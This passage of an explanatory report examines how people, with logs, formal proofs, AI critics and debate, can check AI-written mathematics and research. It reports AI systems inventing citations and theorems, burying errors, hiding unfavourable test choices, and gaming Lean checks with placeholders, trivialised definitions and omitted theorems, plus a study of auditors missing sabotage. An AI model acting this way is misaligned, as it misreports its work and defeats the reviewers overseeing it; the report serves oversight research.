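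OpenAI did better with an internal model, but its staff also misjudged some of the output. On 14 February its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company believed six of its ten proofs had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI put the number at five or more. It had withdrawn its proof of problem 2 after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

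The company's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented on them, and chose the best of several attempts at some problems. One mistake in six is too little data to estimate an error rate, and the team was in a hurry. But its members had mathematical training and more contact with the model than an outside reviewer would have. One of the researchers said that problems 4 and 6 came from fields familiar to many of them. They may have been close to non-experts on some of the others.

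Outside experts also found the checking hard. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes models that cite a published result as stronger than it is, or bury a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. The mathematician Daniel Litt told the magazine that students don't try to make errors, whereas the models "are not very honest". Abouzaid said that some of the mistakes were ones nobody who understood the terminology would make. A reader could plausibly miss such unfamiliar errors, because correct use of advanced terms normally suggests that an author has mastered the basics, which the reader may then not check. Harvard FAS reports that the organisers found some solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness".

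### The refereed second round

For the second round, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 specialists to referee the answers. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that four systems produced 39 solutions to ten new problems. Two or three referees read each solution, mostly during a two-day meeting at Harvard, without knowing which system had written it. They could ask each other for mathematical clarification but had to make their own judgements.

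A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical gap counted as minor only if the referee was so confident a specialist could fix it that they saw no need to check the correction. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a passing solution. The best system, ProofCouncil, passed on six, according to its developers' own account, *ProofCouncil* (2026). Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives six or seven because some solutions were borderline.

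The failures required very different things of a reader.

| What the AI-written solution did | What a reader needed to catch it |
|---|---|
| Quoted a theorem almost equivalent to the one it had to prove, from a paper that does not contain it | The cited paper |
| Stated two inequalities whose sides grow at different rates when the shapes are enlarged | A short calculation |
| Relied on two key lemmas that the cited sources do not seem to contain, one of them false | The sources and specialist knowledge |
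| Tried to prove that the answer was no when it was yes | The correct answer, or the ability to find the broken step |

A careful non-expert would have a fair chance of catching the first of these, although the notation might make it hard to tell whether the cited paper contained an equivalent statement. All three referees spotted the invented theorem. In at least a dozen of the 39 solutions, referees flagged citations that were wrong, were invented or did not support the text, so checking sources would have been worthwhile.

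The referees also noticed that the AI solutions tended to cover routine steps in meticulous detail and skip over the hardest ones, sometimes with a phrase such as "standard arguments". This could easily mislead a non-expert. Suppose a proof has 18 routine steps and two hard ones, and the error is in a hard one. A non-expert who can follow only the routine steps could find all 18 correct and become more confident in the proof without having checked either hard step.

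Extra detail was a problem for specialists too. One correct solution was so pedantic that its referees struggled to follow the reasoning. But a reader who knows about the pattern can treat thin passages as a clue to possible errors. A manager who couldn't repair a proof can still ask why the step that the whole proof depends on takes up only two lines.

Some failures were disclosed in the solutions themselves. One ProofCouncil solution included a clear statement that the main result was unproved, and one from another system, Momus, included an acknowledgment that it was only partial. A non-expert could have rejected both by reading these statements.

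The round does not provide a detection rate because the organisers did not plant errors. If every referee missed a fault in a proof, the organisers would have counted the proof as correct. The referees were also experts in the field who had time set aside for the task and could compare the AI's approach with a human solution. The results show what AI errors look like to people who can find them, but not how many of those errors non-experts would have caught.

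### Fewer errors, each harder to catch

AI systems have improved quickly since then. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil had solved nine of ten problems in a third round, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved seven with one attempt per problem. The problems and scoring had changed, so *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the second and third rounds into one success rate. But public models solved two of ten problems in February, and the choice of problems alone can't explain such a large difference.

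The scoring in the third round also encouraged systems to leave a problem blank when they couldn't solve it, because a wrong solution could lose points while a blank one scored zero. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system left some problems unanswered. Leaving a problem blank helps a non-expert more than almost any improvement in presentation, because the reader then has no wrong proof to catch.

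Nine of ProofCouncil's ten solutions were correct, but about a third of the ten received a negative average score for exposition, so at least two correct proofs must have been badly written. A reader who judged them by their prose might have rejected them. Judging work by its writing can therefore raise the false alarm rate, although the more familiar worry is that reviewers will accept fluent nonsense.

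OpenAI's large release of mathematics that month shows a similar improvement. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems with full or partial solutions, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI gave its model. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others within four days, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Many of the results came with machine-checked proofs. The figures cover only the problems for which OpenAI chose to publish results.

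Published human research also contains errors that reviewers missed. The AI checker in *To Err Is Human* found several mistakes per published machine-learning paper. Human authors face pressure to win approval too, because their careers depend on getting papers past reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains hidden errors, but argue that AI-written research is under more of this pressure. That is plausible, because training can adjust a model on a vast number of ratings, while a researcher receives a few reviews a year. Nobody has measured the difference by giving the same reviewers comparable human and AI errors.

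Whether fewer but subtler errors are an improvement depends on how good the reviewer already was at catching errors. A reviewer who catches 30% of invalid reports lets through 14 of the 20 in every 100. If the errors became invisible, all 20 would get through, which is worse but not enormously so. If a new system produced only five invalid reports per 100, fewer would get through than before, even if this reviewer caught none of them.

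A specialist who catches 90% of the 20 invalid reports lets only two through. If subtler errors halved that detection rate to 45%, 11 would get through, and the number of invalid reports would have to fall below four per 100 to bring the number missed back to two. Subtler errors therefore do the most damage where review used to work well, while the number of errors matters more where reviewers already missed most of them.

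Ordering more reports can cancel out the gain. If five reports per 100 are invalid and a reviewer misses 90% of them, 4.5 get through, far fewer than the original 14. But if the organisation responds to cheap reports by ordering 500 instead of 100, 22.5 get through. It would then be acting on more invalid reports than before, even though a smaller share of its reports would be invalid.

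## Reviewing with logs, code and machine-checked proofs

Most of the reviewers described so far had only the finished text. An AI system that does research also leaves an *artifact trace*, meaning the code, logs and raw data it produced. With the trace, a reviewer can find faults that no reader could find from the paper alone. A computer can also check every step of a mathematical proof, if someone writes the proof in a suitable form.

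### Four faults in automated research

Luo and colleagues looked for four faults in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2: selecting by test score, choosing easy benchmarks (standard datasets for comparing methods), letting test data leak into training, and reporting only the most flattering measure of success.

They built an artificial task so they would know what a legitimate result looked like. The systems had to develop models that classify strings of coloured shapes according to a fixed rule. To test for leakage, the team gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label. With 20% wrong labels, even a model that has learned the rule perfectly scores only about 80%. The AI Scientist v2 nevertheless reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.5% in a fourth.

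Like Agent Laboratory, the system had tested its models on part of the supplied data or on data it had generated. This choice of test data, not leakage, was the cause, and the system's papers did not always disclose it. Anyone who knew about the wrong labels could have rejected the four results immediately, but in ordinary research readers rarely know the highest score an experiment could legitimately reach.

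The systems also chose benchmarks badly. Agent Laboratory mostly picked from the first four of the 20 on its list, whatever their difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 chose an easy benchmark in 18% of its plans without information about the best existing scores, and in 47% with it. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system deliberately picked flattering measures, although Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first.

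### Two projects that produce the same paper

Choosing a model by its test score shows why a reviewer's skill sometimes doesn't help. Suppose one project trains a single model, E, tests it once and reports a score of 74%. Another trains five models, tests them all and reports only E because it scored highest. The second project's log contains these results, which are made up for illustration.

| Model | Validation score | Test score |
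|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 70% |
| B | 72% | 71% |
| C | 71% | 69% |
| D | 70% | 70% |
| E | 69% | 74% |

The two papers could be word-for-word identical, yet 74% is a fair estimate of how the model will do on new data only in the first. In the second, it is probably too high because luck helped E win.

The log makes the fault fairly easy to see. The choice should have depended only on validation results, but E came last on validation and first on the test. A non-expert who knows that rule could spot the problem if the log includes all five models and someone points them to the right table.

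### How much the trace helped an AI auditor

Luo and colleagues tested how much the code and logs help an auditor detect faults, using a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the auditor. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it, and planted the fault where the AI systems had not produced enough examples. They had the model judge each project from the paper alone and again with the code and logs, and told it which fault to look for.

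| Fault | Detection rate, paper alone → with trace | False alarm rate, paper alone → with trace |
|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 67% → 87% | 52% → 42% |
| Leaked test data | 47% → 83% | 56% → 22% |
| Flattering measure | 42% → 76% | 44% → 29% |
| Selection by test score | 32% → 67% | 25% → 27% |
| All four | 47% → 78.3% | 44.3% → 30% |

Overall, the share of correct verdicts rose from 51% to 74%. In the later version cited by *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, it reached 81.5% with the trace. The auditor and the faults were the same in both conditions, so the improvement must come from the extra material.

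If 20% of reports are invalid, about 7% of those this auditor approves with the trace would be invalid. With the paper alone, the share would stay close to 20%. But out of 100 reports, the auditor with the trace would reject 24 valid ones along with about 16 invalid ones, so an organisation would need someone to recheck the rejections.

The results may overstate how well the method works. When the team planted leakage in a project, they changed its logs to match, so they did not test the audit on false or incomplete logs. Artificial tests can also be easier than real work. *scicode-lint* (2026), which describes an automated checker for methodological bugs in scientific code, reports 97.7% accuracy on files prepared for testing and 62% on code from published papers.

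*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) tested human auditors, which Luo and colleagues did not. Given reports and logs, the auditors told flawed projects from sound ones only slightly better than chance. People can miss the decisive line in a log among thousands of others, which is an obvious reason to have an AI tool read the logs too. One scientist quoted in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) credited an AI tool with finding a bias in a paper's code that nobody could have found from the manuscript.

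Some faults are hard to find even when reviewers can read the code, because they also need to know what the code should do. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tested AI auditors on 81 faulty pieces of scientific code. Depending on the set-up, the auditors missed between 7 and 19 of them in all sixteen readings. Raters judged that for most of these, the written description did not make clear what the correct code would be. A clearer description might have helped the auditors find these faults, though more readings probably would not have helped much.

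### Were the best FARS papers sound?

The experts who reviewed the FARS papers worked from full traces. Tang and colleagues chose 88 reviewers from 583 volunteers, and the 55 who took part submitted 282 valid reviews. All 88 had reviewed papers before, and 72 had reviewed more than 20. The reviewers were told not to assume good faith, to check each paper's claims against its code, logs and raw output, and to look for eight kinds of problem, including invented citations, invented results and contradictory numbers.

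The integrity flags on 39 papers came from 47 reviews, 17% of the total. Reviewers described problems more often than they flagged them. A language model that sorted their comments found at least one of the eight problems in 44% of reviews. Reviewers nearly always raised a flag when they mentioned a method or baseline that the system had made up (20 of 22 reviews). They did so in only 22 of the 64 reviews that mentioned badly designed experiments, a category that includes unfair comparisons and suppressed results. Some of those design faults were surely minor, but suppressing a result can invalidate a paper as thoroughly as inventing one.

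The highly rated papers may also have had faults, even though the flags came mostly with low scores. A reviewer who misses a fault has no reason to lower the score, so the pattern would look much the same if the faults in those papers were just harder to find.

Reviewers were less confident when they gave high scores, averaging 4.30 out of 5 for confidence when they gave a 0 and 3.46 when they gave a 6. Sixteen papers had an average score of 6, the threshold for acceptance, but 14 of them had only one reviewer. Only two of the 95 papers with two or more reviewers reached that average. Another paper received scores of 6, 6 and 4, and one of its reviewers flagged a possible problem in the underlying files.

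The highly rated papers were probably somewhat sounder, because comparing a paper with its code makes it easy to confirm that a method was made up. How much sounder is unknown, because Tang and colleagues had no independent list of the faults in each paper and no comparison group that reviewed the papers without traces. Rerunning the experiments behind the 16 top papers would be a cheap start. FARS spent $1,120 per paper on everything from the idea to the final text, so the reruns should cost less than $18,000 in total. They would reveal scores that nobody could reproduce, but they could miss badly designed experiments, which can give the same misleading answer every time.

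A trace is also more useful if the AI system cannot edit it afterwards. In FARS, a separate program gives the AI its experiments one at a time. As soon as a task ends, the program saves the task's output to version control, which keeps earlier copies of every file. If the AI later left a bad result out of the paper, the saved copy should still show it.

### What a proof assistant guarantees

A *proof assistant* is software that checks proofs written as code. In Lean, a widely used one, the author defines the objects, states a theorem about them and writes a proof. The part of Lean called the *kernel* does the final check that each step follows the rules of logic. The kernel is kept small so that people can audit it. Authors can build on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked.

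*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) explains that a proof that passes the checker and uses no unproved assumptions can be wrong only if the checker is faulty. Nobody has to trust the AI's reasoning, or even follow it. Lean would catch a mistake like the sign error in OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts, because the next step of the proof would fail.

But Lean guarantees only that the formal statement is true. A person or an AI still has to compare that statement with the claim in the paper, and small differences matter. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) includes an AI's translation of a basic fact about matrices (grids of numbers): if a collection of matrices contains the product of any two members and the inverse of each one, it must also contain the identity matrix, which plays the role of the number 1.

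On paper, everyone assumes that the matrices in such a group have inverses, but not all matrices do. The AI left that condition out, and Mathlib uses the zero matrix as the inverse of any matrix that doesn't have one. A collection containing only the zero matrix therefore meets both conditions, since zero times zero is zero and its assigned inverse is also zero. But the collection doesn't contain the identity matrix, so the translated statement is false. The code still compiled, meaning that Lean accepted it as properly written.

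In that test, the AI translated 227 statements. Of these, 198 compiled, but only 131 met the standard for preserving the meaning, so about a third of the statements that compiled failed that standard.

Comparing the statements is still far less work than checking a long proof. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. The report was 166 pages long, and formalising and checking the proof in Lean took a further 17 hours. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that the proof concerns fluids driven by an outside force, whereas most people understand the Navier–Stokes problem to be about fluids without one. A mathematician can learn what the result covers by looking for the force in the formal statement, without reading all 166 pages.

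Formal versions of proofs have become common for leading AI results. Anthropic's August 2026 result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function had one, as did many of the proofs OpenAI released in October. Reviewers of these proofs can spend less time looking for broken steps and more time checking whether the definitions and statements are right.

### Proofs that pass without proving the claim

Lean's *sorry* keyword makes it treat a missing proof as complete. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) describes it as a clear sign of a gap in a proof. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs, all from one model on one benchmark, because they relied on such a placeholder. These placeholders are easy to catch because Lean can list every unproved assumption behind a theorem.

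An altered definition is harder to catch. In another 2026 audit that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, a group of AI agents got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through a shortcut in a definition. The list of assumptions does not reveal the shortcut, because the proof is complete, even though the agents have changed what it proves.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes an AI translating an article on congruent numbers into Lean. A whole number is congruent if it is the area of a right-angled triangle whose sides are all whole numbers or fractions. The AI defined "congruent number" as simply "true", which makes every number congruent, so Lean would accept a one-line proof that any particular number is congruent. After the researchers tightened their checks, the AI wrote a correct definition but left out the theorem, and the file compiled again. In another case, the AI translated only half of an "if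 and only if" statement.

A theorem can also have conditions that nothing satisfies, which makes it true but uninformative, like a promise to pay everyone over 200 years old. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such defects in about 10,000 problems from five collections of Lean problems and their variants. Their software reported 4,833 possible defects and proved 398 of them, for example by finding a counterexample. Many of the rest were only warnings, and the variants overlap, so these numbers do not give an error rate.

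The checker can fail too, though this seems to be rare. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug, since fixed, in older versions of Lean that let at least three AI-written proofs pass without the usual check. Checkers that an AI writes for its own project deserve more suspicion. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents built one to certify solutions to optimisation problems and at first reported success on 269 of 289. A later audit, also by agents, found that the checker had accepted steps it should have rejected. After repairs, only 188 of the original results passed, and a new attempt raised the total to 203.

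These failure rates probably do not apply to the best-known AI proofs, which get far more scrutiny than benchmark answers. Careful translation is possible. *M2F* (2026) reports that people compared every theorem its system had to prove with the source textbook and found nothing to correct. They did not rely on AI reviewers, which might miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the translation.

Formal proofs of new results may also take older published results as given. *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a geometry paper, describes using a GPT-6 Astra agent to attack the paper's Lean code for several hours. The agent found one published claim that was wrong but accurately translated into Lean, and one Lean statement that did not match its source. The paper concludes that the formal version is strong evidence but does not replace the researchers' own mathematical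 analysis.

### What a non-expert can check, and what it costs

Experiments have not yet shown how well non-experts do with this material. Some of the checks, however, plainly take more patience than knowledge.

| Material | A careful non-expert can check | An expert still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Whether the reported numbers appear in them, and which experiments the paper omits | Whether the omissions matter |
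| Data | Whether the files have the stated source and size | Whether the data suit the question |
| Code | Whether it runs and gives the reported result | Whether it carries out the method described |
| Formal proof | Whether Lean accepts it, and whether it contains placeholders or unproved assumptions | Whether the statement and definitions match the claim |

The non-expert may need a technician to run the code or Lean, but the results are easy to read. These checks would have caught some of the faults above, such as the 19 proofs with placeholders, but not the 34 tasks with altered definitions. In the economists' terms, the trace gives the buyer verifiability, which had little effect on its own in the credence-goods experiments.

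A non-expert can also prepare the material so that an expert has less to check. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project that lists each theorem in the original paper beside its Lean version and sorts the differences into categories, including missing statements, placeholders, extra conditions and weakened conclusions. A non-expert could probably find the missing statements and placeholders, and leave the expert to decide whether an extra condition is harmless.

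The expert's time is still the main constraint. Gusev and Bernal Neira had AI agents work on optimisation and physical science for a few weeks, using subscriptions that cost $800 a month. The agents produced enough material for 45 papers and eight proposals for laboratory experiments. At three working days each, reviewing all 53 would take one person about 160 working days, and the researchers consider three days too short for a careful check. Some of the results came with Lean proofs, but they had not yet compared the formal statements with the drafts.

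At a hypothetical rate of $500 a day, that review would cost about $80,000. The researchers roughly estimate that the agents' work would have cost a little over $15,000 at the AI companies' pay-per-use prices. Even if formal proofs and complete logs cut the reviewing time by three-quarters, the review would cost about $20,000, more than producing the work.

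## Help for non-experts from AI critics and debates

When experts are scarce, an AI system could do some of the checking and leave the decision to a non-expert. This works only if the AI finds the real faults and the non-expert, who could not have found them alone, can recognise them once the AI points them out.

### Critics, consultants and debaters

A *critic* lists the work's faults for the person judging it. In *consultancy*, one adviser argues for a single answer, and the judge can often ask questions. In *debate*, two advisers argue for opposing answers and attack each other's claims.

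Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, a judge only has to recognise a good refutation, without having to find the lie.

### A debate about a test score

Suppose a manager who knows no machine learning must decide whether to believe a paper's claim that a model will be 74% accurate on new data. As in the invented log in the previous section, the team tested five models and reported only model E, which had the highest test score. Two AI advisers have read the log, and one defends the claim while the other attacks it.

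The defender first points out that the team measured E's accuracy on 1,000 examples that were not in its training data. This is true, but the manager can't tell whether it is enough. The attacker replies that the team tested five models on those examples and reported only one in the paper. This makes the manager's task much easier, because instead of having to think of everything that can make a test score misleading, they only have to count the test scores in one table of the log.

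The defender admits that there were five models but argues that the score is still fair if the team chose E because of its validation score. The principle is correct, and a manager who heard only the attacker might not have known it. The attacker answers that E had the lowest validation score of the five, which the manager can also check by reading one column.

In the last round, the advisers argue about how much this matters. The defender says that if all five models were really 70% accurate, the best would score only about 71.7% on average, so E is probably better than the rest. The attacker says some of E's lead must still be luck. The manager can't settle this without statistics, but has learned enough to ask for a test of E on new examples.

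If the manager could have consulted only the defender, they would have had to think to ask how many models the team tested. A critic's list alone would have given them the attacker's first objection, which provided most of the help. Both kinds of help depend on an adviser having found the fault. If neither adviser had opened the log, the two could have debated at length without mentioning the other four models.

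### Early experiments

The first experiments used questions about long passages of text. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer them. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues got better results when they let the advisers read the passage but hid it from the judges, and debate worked better than consultancy in that setup. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) recounts that many of the judges' mistakes in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

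In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges answer questions about a passage the judges could not see. Making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But when Kenton and colleagues tested judges who could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest that some of the earlier gains came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. An adviser can help a manager who never opens the log by quoting the right line, as it can for a judge who can't see the passage. Quoting may not help a reviewer who can't follow a proof, because they already have all the evidence.

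### Debates about ten technologies

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent experiment with human judges, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited non-experts online and asked them about ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, played the debaters and the consultant. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

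One debate concerned US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The first debater defended the statement that the government banned these flights and so constrained an existing market, arguing that Concorde began commercial service in 1976 and that a 1973 US ban kept it off profitable American routes. The second defended the statement that the government funded research and lost interest after concluding that such flights were not viable. This debater argued that the research had failed and that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist.

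A judge who knows nothing about aviation policy can now ask the simpler question of whether Concorde ever carried passengers. But the first debater's own dates put the ban three years before the market it supposedly constrained, even though that debater's statement was the one counted as correct. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists verify them.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
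|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Correct before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Correct after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence, out of 100 | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

Debate corrected far more answers than it made wrong. Consultancy changed about as many answers for the worse as for the better, which makes sense because the team had the consultant defend the false statement as often as the true one. Consultancy also raised confidence more than debate did. A manager who questions an AI about its own report could easily become more confident in the answer without becoming more likely to be right.

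A gain of about ten percentage points is probably a better estimate of the benefit from debate than sixteen. The participants started below 50% and ended with 53 correct answers out of 92, only seven more than guessing would give on average. Guessing alone would produce a result at least that far from half in about one experiment in six. Two other groups in the study also read debates and answered again before discussing them. Accuracy across the 324 people in all three groups rose from 48% to 59%.

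People who started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, improved from 20% to 44% accuracy but were still wrong more often than right. Confidence after a debate was informative, since participants who rated theirs at 75 or more were right about 74% of the time.

The questions were about facts rather than long chains of reasoning, and nobody had to judge a whole paper, but participants were not allowed to look anything up. A manager who could look up Concorde might do much better than 59%, while one judging a derivation with a wrong sign might do worse.

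### AI systems as judges

Carro and colleagues also tried AI judges, with mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which was not a statistically significant change. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, fell from 72% to 48%. Most of the larger models could already answer many of the questions from their training, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy.

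Elasky and colleagues used only AI judges and harder tasks (976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles). A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it. In debate, a critic then agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model decided whether it was correct. Both the proposer and the critic chose their own positions, unlike the debaters in the other experiments, who were assigned theirs.

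Debate beat consultancy in three of the five pairs of models tested. In those three, the judges' detection rate for wrong answers rose by 7 to 10 percentage points, while their false alarm rate hardly changed. These pairs differed from the other two in that the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself.

In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and adding it seems to have made the judge check less. Without a critic, one judge, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and mostly summarised the advisers' arguments. People may also check less for themselves when a report comes with a confident list of faults.

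Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first objection. Judges who also read the rebuttals reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. The conditions for success are plausible but not established, since only five pairs of models were tested. Still, the result suggests that a single independent critique may substitute for a debate with less work.

### How many planted errors AI critics find

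A critique is only useful if it identifies the error that matters. Researchers have tested whether critiques do this by planting errors in papers, as medical journals did with human reviewers.

| Test | Planted errors | Best system's detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Litvak, ten psychology papers | 100 | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, 15 astrophysics papers | 177 | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, 15 machine-learning papers | 180 | 81% |
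| Xi and colleagues, machine-learning papers | 713 | 39% within ten passages |
| *ProReviewer*, one error in each paper | 115 | 27% |

In Litvak's test of 100 errors, GPT-5.5 did best, at about 30 cents per paper. A commercial reviewing tool that cost about $50 per paper caught 57, including some that no other system found. Another commercial reviewing tool did worst, catching 30.

Every system missed seven of the deletions, one of which removed a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. A debate would have helped only if one of the debaters had noticed that the statement was missing.

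The lower scores come from tests that used different models and scoring methods. Xi and colleagues asked models to rank the passages most likely to contain the error. GPT-5, the best of the 2025 models they tested, included the right passage in its top three for 19% of errors and its top ten for 39%. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested a much smaller model and counted an error as found only if the final review mentioned it. The system sometimes recorded an error in its working notes but left it out of the review.

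How much an AI critic helps a non-expert can depend on the model they choose and the instructions they give it. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models with the same one-sentence request for a referee report on the astrophysics papers. GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. A 978-line set of instructions raised Gemini's score to 37.3% and Claude's to 53.3%, but barely changed GPT-5.5's. Someone who types a short request into whatever model their office provides could therefore get a very poor critic without knowing it.

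A critic with access to sources may not use them. In the astrophysics test, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could download the papers a manuscript cited but never did. It caught 27% of the citation errors even with the detailed instructions. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, was required to retrieve the cited papers and caught 47%.

Many of these scores are well above the roughly 30% of major errors that human reviewers found in medical papers. The comparison is loose because the papers and errors were different, but the best AI critics can find many errors that a busy expert might miss. Most of the models in the table are no longer the latest.

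### Which entries on the list are right

In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), every AI model criticised every claim it was asked to review. One of the researchers checked 100 of the reviews by hand and found that 44 identified the actual flaw, while the other 56 raised only other concerns. A non-expert who took any criticism as a sign that the claim was flawed would have been right every time in this sample, but for the wrong reason in more than half the cases.

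Long lists of comments make this worse. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, about 51 per paper, and caught about seven planted errors in each. Litvak did not check whether the other comments identified real faults in the original papers, were trivial or were wrong.

Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms by giving each system copies of the papers without planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections to these copies were clearly false. But among the leading systems, 30% of objections to mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of objections about general issues. Non-experts are also least able to check objections to mathematics. AI models judged most of the objections, so the figures may miss mistakes that the judges and critics share.

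Sound papers can still draw many objections even when a low share of an AI critic's objections are false. Skepthical raised 106 objections to the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper. Some may have been correct, since unaltered papers also contain faults. But a manager who rejected every paper with an objection would reject almost every paper.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 specialist scientists spent a total of 469 hours rating 2,960 comments from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They considered 82% to 86% of the AI comments correct, depending on the model, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the worst. Correct AI comments were more often significant than correct comments from the best human reviewers.

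This is a good record, but a non-expert still has to work out which comments are wrong. If each comment has an 85% chance of being correct and the chances are independent, a list of five has only a 44% chance of containing no mistakes. Even two specialists rating the same comment agreed on its correctness only 86% of the time.

How much a critic helps therefore depends on how well the manager can judge its objections. Suppose again that 20 of 100 reports are invalid. A critic raises a serious, correct objection to 70% of the invalid reports and a serious but mistaken one to 30% of the valid reports. The manager approves every report that receives no serious objection.

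| How the manager treats serious objections | Invalid reports caught, of 20 | Valid reports rejected, of 80 | Invalid among the approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes all of them | 14 | 24 | 9.7% |
| Judges 80% of them correctly | 11.2 | 4.8 | 10.5% |
| Guesses which are right | 7 | 12 | 16.0% |

A manager who guesses whether the critic's objections are right does barely better than the reviewer in the first section, who had no critic. Of the reports that reviewer approved, 16.3% were invalid. Believing every objection works better than guessing if rejecting sound reports does little harm. But a manager who can judge most objections correctly gets nearly the same protection against invalid reports and rejects far fewer sound ones.

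### Checking one objection instead of a whole paper

The best reason for optimism is that checking a specific objection is usually easier than searching a whole paper for faults. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser checking a conference schedule for conflicts. If the schedule breaks one of its 50 requirements, the organiser would have to check 48, chosen at random, to have at least a 95% chance of finding the problem. If an AI critic points out that two sessions are booked into the same room, the organiser only has to check that one conflict.

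The advantage only applies to objections that the critic raises. If the critic finds nothing, the organiser still doesn't know whether the schedule has a conflict, and has to either trust the critic or do the 48 checks. A critic can therefore help a non-expert reject bad work more easily than it can help them approve good work.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a series of small checks can reliably establish a claim when one large check would be too difficult. The person has to do each check correctly, and more checks mean more chances to make a mistake. If someone does each check correctly 95% of the time and rejects a claim if any check fails, a true claim has about a 60% chance of passing ten checks. Zhang and colleagues did not test the theory on people.

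Earlier studies with people had mixed results. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that critiques written by a model helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. But in 2020 experiments where each person saw only one step of an argument, judgements of the steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Breaking an argument into small pieces can remove the context a reader needs to judge each one. In a fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, explanations from a language model helped people work faster but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

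In the study of *Nature*-family papers, an AI critic wrongly claimed that a paper on air pollution had not corrected for a known bias in climate models. The paper devotes several lines and an equation to that correction. A patient non-expert could search for "bias" or "calibration", find the passage and at least ask the critic to explain it.

The other comment criticised a particle-physics paper for leaving out details that outsiders would need to reproduce its analysis. The details were missing, but a specialist explained that CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, keeps them internally and does not expect authors to publish them. A non-expert who checked the paper would have seen that the details were missing and wrongly concluded that the objection was serious.

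The second kind of mistake seems to be more common. Of scientists' 260 comments about weaknesses in the AI reviews, 54 were about ignorance of a field's norms, 46 about unreasonable demands, and 37 about information that the AI had wrongly called missing. Reading the paper more carefully would mainly help with the last group.

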